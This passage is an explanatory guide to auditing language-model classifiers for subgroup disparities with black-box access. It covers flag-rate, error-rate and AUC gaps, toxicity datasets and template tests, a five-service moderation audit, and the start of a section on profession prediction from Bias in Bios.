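# Measuring Subgroup Disparities in Language Model Outputs with Black-Box Access

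## What a black-box audit of subgroups measures

Companies use large language models to sort text as well as to write it. A news site may have a model rate readers' comments for toxicity and hide those with the highest ratings. A recruiter may have a model read short biographies and match each person to a profession. Either model can do worse for some people than for others. The first might flag harmless comments that mention Muslims more often than harmless comments that mention Christians, and the second might recognise male surgeons more reliably than female ones. Such a difference is a subgroup disparity, where a subgroup is the set of inputs that mention, are written by, or are about people of one demographic group.

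A fairness audit measures the disparity between subgroups, and the auditor often works outside the company that owns the model. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes three parties: a platform that hosts the model, the users of its service, and an auditor, who may be a state regulator, a consulting firm or a group of users. The auditor has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's weights (its learned numbers), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for an input) or its training data. Platforms publish documentation about their systems, some of it required by law, but Biswas and colleagues disregard it because an outsider can't verify it. The auditor's only evidence is therefore the inputs they sent and the outputs they received.

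An audit estimates one defined quantity over a whole population of inputs, and shocking answers get no extra weight in the estimate. In red teaming, by contrast, testers write hostile inputs to provoke bad behaviour. As Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Audit Me If You Can*, red teaming finds failures without estimating how common they are.

Part of the demand for such audits comes from two laws, New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU AI Act. The New York law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the State Comptroller called enforcement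 of the law "ineffective" in December 2025. *Article 10* of the EU Act requires the data sets behind a high-risk system to be examined for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists tools that rank job candidates as high-risk, and the rules for these tools will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

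### The test items and the two tasks

The auditor chooses what to send from a fixed set of texts called the audit pool. Each item in the pool must have a text, the group it belongs to, and a ground-truth label, which is the answer the auditor treats as correct. The auditor sends only the text to the model, then uses the group to sort the model's answers and the label to grade them.

Group information can be hard to get. For audits under Local Law 144, DCWP does not allow employers to use software to guess applicants' sex or race; the data must come from real records or, where those are insufficient, from test data. In Europe, data on ethnicity or religion have special legal protection. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), from the European Parliament and Council, widened the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias, within strict limits, but its recital on the subject refers to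 companies that provide or deploy AI systems and does not mention outside auditors. Public research datasets that already include a group and a label for each text are therefore convenient, and two of them recur throughout the literature on black-box audits.

In the toxicity task, the model reads a comment and returns a score, typically between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more toxic comments. The usual dataset is CivilComments, which contains public comments from English-language news sites. Annotators marked the comments for toxicity and for the identities they target, such as a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation. Hartmann and colleagues used a pool of about 50,000 of these comments to compare dominant with marginalised groups. Each subgroup is the set of comments about a group, whoever wrote them. If the model misses toxic comments about a group, its members face more abuse,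 and if it flags harmless ones, ordinary conversation about the group disappears from the site, often including comments by its members.

In the profession task, the model reads a short biography and names the person's occupation. Each biography in the dataset, Bias in Bios, comes with the person's stated occupation and a binary gender label. Hartmann and colleagues gave about 50,000 biographies to GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and asked it to pick an occupation from a fixed list and state its confidence from 0 to 100. They turned the list into yes-or-no questions by setting each occupation against all the others, such as surgeon or not surgeon. This gives a separate gap between men and women for each profession, which an auditor can compare with the profession's gender balance. The task stands in for screening job candidates. A positive decision is usually welcome here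 but counts against the comment in the toxicity task, so the same gap can favour a group in one task and harm it in the other.

In both tasks, a disparity is specific to a particular collection of texts. If the audit pool differs from the texts a platform handles, the measured disparity can be too large or too small, as Biswas and colleagues warn, however many queries the auditor makes.

### Flag rates and error rates

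Suppose that the model gives a plain decision on each text, flagged or not flagged, where "flagged" stands for any positive decision, including a match to a profession. The simplest comparison takes the share of texts that the model flags in each group and subtracts:

flag rate gap = P(flagged | group A) − P(flagged | group B)

The vertical bar means "given that the text belongs to". Researchers also call this quantity the demographic parity gap. A negative value means that the model flags group B more often. Biswas and colleagues built their work on it because an auditor can compute it from the model's answers alone, without ground-truth labels. In one of their toxicity audits on CivilComments, with Christians as group A and Muslims as group B, the gap was −0.228, meaning the model flagged comments about Muslims nearly 23 percentage points more often.

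Whoever commissions the audit sets a tolerance τ. The model passes if the estimated gap lies between −τ and τ, and fails otherwise.

A flag rate does not depend on whether the flags were right. For that the auditor needs the labels, which split each group's texts into true positives-to-be (the toxic comments, the actual surgeons) and the rest. Two rates then describe the model's behaviour on each part:

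true-positive rate = P(flagged | truly positive)

false-positive rate = P(flagged | truly negative)

With these rates in hand for both groups, the auditor subtracts as before:

true-positive rate gap = P(flagged | truly positive, group A) − P(flagged | truly positive, group B)

false-positive rate gap = P(flagged | truly negative, group A) − P(flagged | truly negative, group B)

The true-positive rate gap and the false-positive rate gap are both performance gaps, meaning differences between subgroups in how often the model is right or how well it performs. In the fairness literature, "equality of opportunity" means that the true-positive rate gap is zero, and "equalized odds" means that both gaps are zero.

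A model can flag comments about one group more often than comments about another even when its error rates are the same for both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments about group A are toxic, and 200 of 1,000 about group B are. If the model catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the others in both groups, it flags 135 comments about group A and 220 about group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
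| Comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly toxic | 100 | 200 |
| Toxic and flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless but flagged | 45 | 40 |
| All flagged | 135 | 220 |
| Flag rate | 13.5% | 22% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |

The flag rate gap is −8.5 percentage points, so the model would fail an audit with a tolerance of 5 points. But the model is equally likely to flag a toxic comment about either group, and equally likely to leave a harmless one unflagged. The whole gap arises because there are twice as many toxic comments about group B as about group A, so it does not indicate a difference in how well the model performs for the two groups.

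The arithmetic behind this is short. If p is the share of a group's texts that are truly positive, then

flag rate = p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

When both groups have the same two error rates, subtracting one flag rate from the other leaves

flag rate gap = (p for A − p for B) × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

which in the example is (0.10 − 0.20) × (0.90 − 0.05) = −0.085. The second bracket can never exceed 1 in size. So if the error rates really are equal, the flag rate gap cannot be larger than the difference between the groups' true shares. This gives an auditor without labels something to work with. In the audit with the gap of −0.228, equal error rates would require the toxic share of comments about Muslims to exceed that of comments about Christians by at least 22.8 points. If the auditor has good reason to think the real difference is smaller,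 then the model's error rates must differ between the groups, even though the flag rates alone do not tell the auditor which rate differs or in whose favour.

An audit of flag rates can also miss a real disparity. If a different model flags 150 of the same comments in each group, the flag rate gap is zero. Suppose the flagged comments are 90 toxic and 60 harmless in group A, and 120 toxic and 30 harmless in group B. The true-positive rate is then 90% for A and 60% for B. The model leaves up 80 toxic comments about group B and 10 about group A, but an audit of flag rates would pass it at any tolerance.

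Whether two groups have equal error rates depends on what the auditor divides by. In the table, 45 of the 135 flagged comments about group A were harmless (a third), compared with 40 of 220 for group B (about 18%). A moderator who reviews only the flagged comments would see the model make proportionally more mistakes on group A. This gap arises because the groups have different shares of toxic comments. No adjustment of the model could remove it while keeping the two error rates equal across groups, unless the model flagged no harmless comments or caught no toxic ones. An audit report should name the rate it compares, because "the model is equally accurate for both groups" could mean several things.

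The flag rate gap is still useful for measuring outcomes, such as whose comments come down or who gets through to the interview. According to DCWP, an audit under Local Law 144 must report, at a minimum, the rate at which a tool selects or scores people in each category of sex and race or ethnicity, along with an impact ratio. The impact ratio divides a category's rate by that of the most favoured category, so if a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The calculation doesn't require knowing which applicants would have been good at the job. Flag rates can also be useful where labels exist but are unreliable, because errors in the ground-truth labels can hide a disparity as well as create one. If annotators judged comments about group B too harshly, a model that copied them would show no performance gap.

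### AUC and the AUC gap

The rates above apply to decisions, but many commercial models return a score and let the customer choose a threshold. One news site may hide everything that scores above 0.5 and another only what scores above 0.9, and each threshold gives a different pair of error rates. Hartmann and colleagues therefore use the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

For one group, the AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive text above a randomly chosen negative one:

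AUC for group A = P(score of a positive from A > score of a negative from A)

A model that always puts toxic comments above harmless ones has an AUC of 1, and one that scores at random has an AUC of about 0.5. The letters stand for "area under the curve". The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and the area beneath it equals this probability. The AUC gap is then

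AUC gap = AUC for group A − AUC for group B

An auditor can calculate an AUC by hand by counting pairs. Suppose that in group A the model gave the two truly toxic comments scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the three harmless ones 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Matching each toxic comment with each harmless one makes six pairs. The comment at 0.9 scores higher than all three harmless ones, and the comment at 0.6 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, which gives an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

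In group B, the toxic comments scored 0.8 and 0.4, and the harmless ones scored 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The toxic comment at 0.8 scored higher than all three harmless ones, and the one at 0.4 scored higher than only the one at 0.1. The toxic comment therefore scored higher in 4 of the 6 pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. The AUC gap is 1/6, or about 0.17, in favour of group A.

Both comments in each pair are about the same group. Some other metrics mix a subgroup with the rest of the data, for example by comparing a toxic comment about B with a harmless comment about A. If the texts that the auditor has queried from a group are all toxic, or all harmless, there are no pairs and the group has no AUC. Hartmann and colleagues treat the gap as missing in that case, which happens only when the auditor has made very few queries. A tie in scores usually counts as half a correctly ordered pair. Ties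 are common when a model answers in round numbers, as it may when asked for its confidence from 0 to 100.

A gap of 0.17 would be very large in a real audit. Hartmann and colleagues worked with gaps of about 0.14 in a toxicity model they had deliberately biased and roughly 0.02 to 0.045 for GPT-4.1-mini on biographies. An AUC gap of 0.02 means that the model misorders two more pairs per hundred for one group than for the other. Differences of that size are easy to miss in a small sample. In the example above, if the toxic comment about group B that scored 0.4 had scored 0.6, it would have ranked above two harmless comments instead of one, raising group B's AUC to 5/6 and eliminating the gap.

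### Which metric suits which audit

If the platform applies a fixed threshold, or if its system returns only yes or no, the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates are the natural choice because they describe the decisions people experience. If a site hides every comment scoring above 0.8, an AUC would still count how well the model orders comments between 0.1 and 0.3, which has no effect on what the site hides.

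The AUC gap suits a model whose customers set their own thresholds, because the auditor cannot know those thresholds in advance. Hartmann and colleagues favour it for this reason, arguing that it captures disparities across all possible thresholds. It captures disparities in ranking but misses disparities in the general level of the scores. This is a serious limitation, because a model with an AUC gap of zero can still give one subgroup generally higher scores than another.

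To see why, suppose the model gives every comment in a group C exactly half the score of its counterpart in group A. Group C's toxic comments then score 0.45 and 0.30, and its harmless ones 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. Halving the scores doesn't change their order, so group C also has an AUC of 5/6, and the AUC gap between A and C is zero. But a customer who flags every comment scoring 0.5 or above will catch both toxic comments in group A, wrongly flag one of its three harmless ones, and flag nothing in group C. The true-positive rate is therefore 100% in group A and 0% in group C, even though their AUCs are identical.

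A threshold of 0.25 for group C would give the same decisions as a threshold of 0.5 for group A. So groups with equal AUCs can be treated equally if each has its own threshold, but most platforms apply one threshold to everyone.

Two groups can also have different AUCs but the same error rates at a particular threshold. Groups A and B had AUCs of 5/6 and 4/6, but with a threshold of 0.75 the model catches one of two toxic comments in each group and wrongly flags none, so a customer using that threshold would see no gap in error rates on these ten comments. The gap would be large if the customer flagged everything at 0.5 or above, because the model would then catch both toxic comments for A but only one for B, and wrongly flag one harmless comment for A and two for B.

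If the auditor has no ground-truth labels, they can compute only the flag rate gap, and they should report it as a difference in outcomes. If they have both labels and scores, they can choose among the metrics after querying, because the same model answers yield the AUC gap and the error rate gaps at any threshold. Reporting the error rates at two or three plausible thresholds next to the AUC gap therefore requires no further queries, and it would reveal a case like group C.

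## Measuring gaps in toxicity ratings

An auditor of a toxicity model first chooses texts, either real comments or sentences built from templates, and records which group each one is about. They then send the texts to the model, collect a score or a verdict for each, and compute the gap between groups. If they find a gap, they look for its cause, which may be the model, differences in what people write about each group, or the labels.

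Two findings from the late 2010s prompted much of this work. As Badhe and Tiwari recount in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), Lucas Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that classifiers are more likely to flag harmless texts as toxic when they contain words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers often mistake African American English for hate speech. Dixon's subgroups are texts that mention a group, while Sap's are texts in a dialect that members of the group use. Most later audits define subgroups by mention, as Dixon and colleagues did.

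### Choosing the texts and assigning groups

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the identity labels in CivilComments. The paper came from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the toxicity service Perspective API. Crowd workers rated about 1.8 million comments as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. For 450,000 of the comments, workers also selected the identities each comment referred to from a list covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability.

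The identity label records whether a comment mentions a group, so a comment that defends Muslims and one that insults them both belong to the Muslim subgroup. Human readers also catch references that a search for identity words would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". However, Borkan and colleagues used a model to preselect some of the 450,000 comments so that workers would see enough identity mentions. An auditor shouldn't use this subset to estimate how often people discuss each group.

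Toxic comments make up 8% of the whole dataset, 13.7% of comments that mention women and 28.4% of those that mention gay people. If a classifier flagged 90% of toxic comments and 5% of non-toxic ones in both groups, as in the earlier example, the difference in toxicity between the two groups would alone produce a flag rate gap of about 12.5 percentage points. Some groups are also small. Only 2,499 comments mention transgender people, and about 530 of those are toxic.

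An auditor can instead write the texts. Dixon and colleagues built about 77,000 short sentences by inserting 50 identity terms into templates, with half of the sentences for each term toxic and half harmless. These templates are identity-controlled, meaning that each sentence appears for several groups with only the group's name changed. The auditor knows which group each sentence is about without asking anyone, and every group has the same share of toxic texts.

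### Obtaining a score or a verdict

Commercial moderation services usually return a separate score for each kind of harmful content, and their categories rarely match a dataset's labels. In *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five such services, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) identified the categories closest to each dataset's definition of hate or toxicity and took the highest of those scores.

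To get ratings from a general-purpose language model, the auditor has to write a prompt. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) asked four models to label each text hateful or non-hateful, state a confidence from 0 to 1 and give a brief reason. It set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0. To compute an AUC from such answers, an auditor must first convert them to hatefulness scores. A confidence of 0.9 in "non-hateful", for example, becomes a score of about 0.1. The converted scores may still rank texts badly, because a model can be confident in wrong labels. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the four models, gave a confidence of 0.9 or more for 84% of its wrong labels.

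Each version of a template should go to the model in a separate request, because a model that sees all the versions at once can make its answers match. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a remedy for bias, with a prompt that shows the model every version of a sentence and tells it to keep the probabilities within 0.02 of each other. An auditor who sent the versions together might measure a consistency that disappears on a real site, where comments arrive one at a time.

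### Comparing a subgroup with the rest of the comments

As group C showed, with scores exactly half of group A's, the AUC gap misses a general shift in scores. Borkan and colleagues call the AUC within one group the subgroup AUC, and they designed two further AUCs that can register such a shift. Both compare texts about the group with the background, which is the rest of the data:

BPSN AUC = P(toxic background text scores above harmless text about the group)

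BNSP AUC = P(toxic text about the group scores above harmless background text)

The abbreviations stand for "background positive, subgroup negative" and "background negative, subgroup positive", where a positive is a toxic text.

The table applies all three to group C, with group A as the background.

| Metric for group C | Toxic scores | Harmless scores | Pairs in the correct order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
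| Subgroup AUC | 0.45, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.45, 0.30 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |

Group C has the same subgroup AUC as group A but a lower BNSP AUC, because toxic comments about C often score below harmless comments about A. A low BNSP AUC therefore suggests that a threshold that suits A will produce false negatives for C.

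Borkan and colleagues found low BPSN AUCs, a warning of false positives, in the first version of Perspective's toxicity model. On the template sentences, the term "homosexual" had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. The model could tell toxic from harmless sentences containing the word, but more than half the time it scored harmless sentences with the word above toxic sentences without it. For "gay", the BPSN AUC was 0.57. In a later version, which Jigsaw had trained on extra harmless texts containing such words, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay".

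These AUCs only register a shift in scores that is large enough to put a harmless text above a toxic one. For smaller shifts, Borkan and colleagues compare like with like, for example harmless texts about the group with harmless background texts:

negative average equality gap = 1/2 − P(harmless background text scores above harmless text about the group)

The result is 0 if neither set tends to score higher, and it can range from −0.5 to 0.5. A second metric makes the same comparison for toxic texts. In the first Perspective model, the word "black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99, which suggests little bias, but a negative average equality gap of 0.26. This gap means that harmless sentences with that word outscored harmless background sentences about 76% of the time. That would matter to a site with a very low threshold but might not matter to one with a high threshold. In one simulation, even the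 full set of metrics showed no bias when a group's scores were more spread out than the background scores but had the same averages.

According to the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), Dixon and colleagues had earlier proposed a single number, the pinned AUC, along with measures of how far each identity term's error rates differ from the overall rates. To compute a pinned AUC, the auditor combines texts about the group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset, then takes the AUC of the mixture. A companion report by Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), explains why they dropped the pinned AUC.

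The mixture contains four kinds of pairs: both texts from the background, both from the group, and the two mixed kinds that the BPSN and BNSP AUCs use. The pinned AUC is the average of their four AUCs, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. If half of the texts in each set are toxic, each kind makes up a quarter of the pairs. If a group has fewer harmless texts, fewer pairs can reveal its false positives, and the pinned AUC rises even though the model hasn't changed.

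Borkan and colleagues showed this by deleting half of the harmless sentences that contained "gay". The first Perspective model's pinned AUC for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, averaged over 100 random deletions. By the weighting above, the share of pairs comparing a harmless "gay" sentence with a toxic background sentence had fallen from 25% to about 17%. In real comments the toxic share differs between groups, so a pinned AUC would partly measure that difference.

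### Swapping only the group's name

The mixed AUCs show which kind of error to expect, but real comments about two groups also differ in topic, length and wording. Wang and Song removed those differences with HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. It covers seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of the 553 templates that name a group, 421 have the same wording for all seven, 325 of them hateful and 96 not. The other 132 exist only for some groups, and most of them test slurs.

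For each group, Wang and Song compute an excess error, which compares the model's mistakes on that group's version of a template with its mistakes on the other six:

Δ_g = (1/|T|) × Σ_t [ e_tg − (1/6) × Σ_h e_th ]

Here T is the set of templates, e_tg is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g and 0 otherwise, and h runs over the other six groups. If the model gets only the version about women wrong, the template adds 1 to the sum for women and −1/6 to each other group's. If it gets all seven versions wrong, the template adds nothing to any sum, because the sentence was hard regardless of group. Wang and Song calculate the excess separately for hateful templates, where a mistake is a miss, and harmless ones, where it is a false positive.

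Since every group has every template, the formula reduces to the group's error rate minus the average error rate of the other six. The control therefore comes from leaving out templates that only some groups have. Wang and Song also use the pairing to estimate uncertainty. They resample whole templates at random, with replacement, so that the seven versions of a sentence stay together. They do this 2,000 times and recalculate the excess each time. The confidence interval is the range of the middle 95% of the results.

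They queried four models in September 2026, all from Chinese developers. Each scored well on balanced accuracy, the usual measure, which averages the share of hateful texts a model flags and the share of harmless texts it does not flag.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
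| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

DeepSeek Flash had the best balanced accuracy but the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the worst balanced accuracy but the smallest gap. Someone choosing a moderation model by overall accuracy would not have learned how well it protects women. Hy4 also missed hateful statements about immigrants 2.9 points more often than the same statements about other groups.

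Four models, seven groups and two kinds of error give 56 estimates, so two or three intervals would exclude zero by chance even if no model were biased. Chance probably doesn't explain the two large gaps for women, because their intervals lie well above zero and earlier researchers found the same weakness in BERT classifiers in 2021 and later in GPT-3.5. The intervals may be slightly too narrow, though, because Hy4's mistakes on different templates weren't independent. HateCheck includes misspelled variants of some sentences, and when Hy4 missed a statement about women, it tended to miss the variant too.

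The results for false positives were different. On all of HateCheck, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, a difference of at least 6.8 points. On the 96 harmless templates that all groups share, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of the 13 statements that GLM wrongly flagged contained reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, and HateCheck includes such statements only for some groups.

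Wang and Song conclude that the disparities in false positives largely vanish under identity control. This conclusion is a little too strong for GLM, where up to half of the difference remains, though 96 templates are too few to measure it well. The disparity that disappears under the control still affects people, since a site using GLM would take down reclaimed slurs written by Black users. The cause would be how the model treats slurs, which calls for a different remedy than a model that reacts to any mention of Black people.

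### Looking for the cause of a gap

An auditor with black-box access can't inspect the model but can ask it for reasons. Wang and Song compared the reasons a model gave on templates where it missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups. For "I have so much disdain for these women", Hy4's explanation described strong personal dislike, while for the same sentence about trans people it described hate speech against a protected characteristic. In 22 of Hy4's 30 such templates, the explanation for the version about women denied that the statement targeted a group or called it personal, but the explanation for another group cited protected status. The pattern appeared in 9 of 16 templates for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

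Part of this contrast is expected, because a model that has answered "non-hateful" will give a reason why the statement isn't hateful. The stated reason also may not be what produced the verdict, and Wang and Song do not assume that it is. They searched for the reasons with text patterns, one of which looks for phrases such as "toward a woman" and has no counterpart for other groups, which may inflate the count for women. The reasons do suggest a specific hypothesis, that these models tend to treat hostility towards women as a quarrel between individuals.

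Differences in meaning between the sentences probably explain some of the gap. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A threat to murder "that woman" may be personal, and a reader might reasonably judge the two versions differently even though HateCheck labels both hateful. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which refers to no one in particular.

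The models did not apply the distinction consistently either. All four made the same mistake on 26 HateCheck sentences, when about three would be expected if their errors were independent. Of the 26, 24 were abuse of individuals or of targets that aren't protected groups, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels non-hateful. The models counted this personal abuse as hate speech, yet some of them rated abuse of women as non-hateful because it was personal. An auditor should report mistakes like these 26 separately, since they reflect a different definition of hate speech from the benchmark's.

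If the models didn't know that sex counts as a protected characteristic, a definition should help. Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex, in the prompt. Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's hardly changed. The definition may have narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the intervals for the Hy4 and DeepSeek changes run from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of 0.5. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points with the definition, which mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. In 13 cases that Hy4 had previously caught, its output now included the explanation that the definition doesn't list immigrants.

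More specific instructions may work better than a definition. Badhe and Tiwari keep a platform's policy text in the prompt and add a short list of rules that a second model derives from 240 to 480 labelled examples. The evaluated model checks exceptions, such as quoted speech, before it checks for violations. This cut false-positive rates for subgroups by up to 24.1 points across three datasets. But their fairness constraint concerns false positives, so the result doesn't show that such rules would help a model catch the hatred of women it now misses.

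### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues ran the procedure at a much larger scale. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective API, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language API. They examined eight groups (Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim) in four English datasets. The hate speech in CivilComments and HateXplain is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus and the partly AI-generated ToxiGen contain more implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs. The team balanced each dataset so that half of the texts were hateful, both overall and within each group.

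On CivilComments, the services differed widely:

| Service | AUC | False-positive rate | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.974 | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective API | 0.972 | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.869 | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 0.817 | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language API | 0.674 | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Amazon and Perspective ordered the comments almost equally well, but Perspective missed more than twice as many toxic ones. Much of that difference comes from the threshold. The threshold mattered more on ToxiGen, where Perspective had an AUC of 0.829 but missed 75.4% of hateful texts while wrongly flagging only 1.2% of the others. A customer could have caught many more hateful texts by lowering the threshold, but Hartmann and colleagues criticise most providers for giving little guidance on how to set it.

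They used the pinned AUC to compare groups. Their balanced data avoid the distortion that led Jigsaw's researchers to drop the metric, but it still doesn't distinguish false positives from misses. On CivilComments, the value for LGBTQIA+ people was the lowest of the eight groups for three of the five services: Amazon (0.85), Perspective (0.86) and OpenAI (0.72). The most extreme result was on ToxiGen, where Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only half of the 400 were hateful.

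To find out whether the group names themselves were responsible, the team replaced 34 words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding dominant groups and measured the difference in score. This gave 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon's templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. LGBTQIA+ terms raised scores on every service. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Terms for Latinx people often lowered scores, which fits the team's finding that services tend to miss hatred of that group. The differences were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, because a sentence that already scores close to 1 has little room to rise.

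The swap results did not always match the error rates. Google performed very poorly on texts about Muslims in two datasets, but swapping in Muslim terms barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words in those texts, such as "Islam", may have caused the errors.

They then estimated how much each word contributed to a mistake by masking words and querying again, a method called SHAP. This took more than a million queries, including two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and Microsoft. Words such as "gay" and "jews" contributed to harmless texts being rated hateful, and positive words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to hateful texts being rated harmless. Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the mistakes. Depending on the service, they thought that 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of the supposed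 misses were not.

Two of the five services are about to close. Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February. Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on 15 March 2027 and offers Azure AI Content Safety as its replacement. Amazon still documents its toxicity function in AWS's *DetectToxicContent*, and the function is not among the three Comprehend features that AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* lists as closed to new customers. Google still documents its service in Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, but customers can now choose a model version, so the default may differ from the model the team tested. The 2024 figures describe the services as they were then, so anyone who wants to rely on them, for these services or for OpenAI's, should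 repeat at least part of the audit.

### Real comments or templates

Real comments give a better estimate than templates of how large a gap is on an actual site. Borkan and colleagues found lower AUCs and more variation between groups on real comments, although broadly the same groups did worst on both. In their tests, templates alone would also have misled an auditor about the newer Perspective model, which had largely lost its bias against "homosexual" on the template sentences. On real comments, the model had improved for short comments, which were the focus of Jigsaw's extra training data, but had changed much less across comments of all lengths.

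With real comments, the groups differ in content, so a gap doesn't by itself show that the model reacts to the group. If the dataset is public, the audited model may also have trained on it. Jigsaw published CivilComments and built Perspective. In *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier version of the commercial audit, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer suspected that Amazon had trained on the data too, because its results were so good. Both services had AUCs of about 0.97 on CivilComments but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets.

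Templates make it much easier to attribute a gap to the group's name, but they cover only the groups and phrasings that someone thought to include. Dixon's set had no usable terms for disability, so the commercial audit's swaps supported no firm conclusion about disabled people. These templates also can't detect the problem Sap and colleagues found, because changing "women" to "Muslims" in a sentence doesn't change its dialect.

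Swapping names in real sentences is a compromise with its own problems. A sentence may rely on a stereotype about one group and make little sense when it names another. Harmless examples can also be scarce. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained the neutral group terms were labeled as hate.

An auditor who can use both real comments and templates should measure the gap in real comments and use templates to test whether the group's name causes it. If the gap persists in the templates, as it did for women in HateCheck, the model is responding to the name or to what the name implies in that sentence. If the gap disappears, as it did for Google with the Muslim terms, the auditor should next examine the labels and the other words in the comments.

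## Measuring gaps in profession prediction

A biography usually states its subject's profession, so the correct answer is less open to dispute than whether a comment is toxic. An auditor can remove that statement, ask the model to predict the profession, and compare how well it does for men and for women.

### Where the biographies and labels come from

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected the standard dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for English lines that began with a name, then "is a" or "is an", then a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent professions in a small part of the archive, merged variants such as "economics professor" into one category, and removed duplicates. This left 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 tokens (words and punctuation marks).

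Seven of the professions are in health (nurse, surgeon, physician, dentist, psychologist, dietitian, chiropractor) and four in teaching or training (professor, teacher, yoga teacher, personal trainer). Eleven are in the arts, design and media (journalist, photographer, filmmaker, poet, painter, composer, comedian, rapper, DJ, model, interior designer). The other six are attorney, paralegal, accountant, architect, software engineer and pastor. Professors account for 118,400 biographies and rappers for 1,406.

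Each biography's first sentence supplies the profession label. If a biography opens with "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", the label is "nurse", and the classifier receives only the text after that sentence, which describes her degree and her work in patient support. The gender label comes from the pronouns. People usually write these biographies about themselves in the third person, so De-Arteaga and colleagues treat "she" or "he" as probably the person's own description.

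Anyone who reuses the dataset should check which part of the text they send to the model. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) keeps the first sentence in its experiments, so the prompt states that Winnie is an American photographer and the model must then give Winnie's occupation. This is a reasonable test of reading, but in an audit it would hide almost any gap between men and women, because the model could copy the answer for both.

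### The finding of 2019

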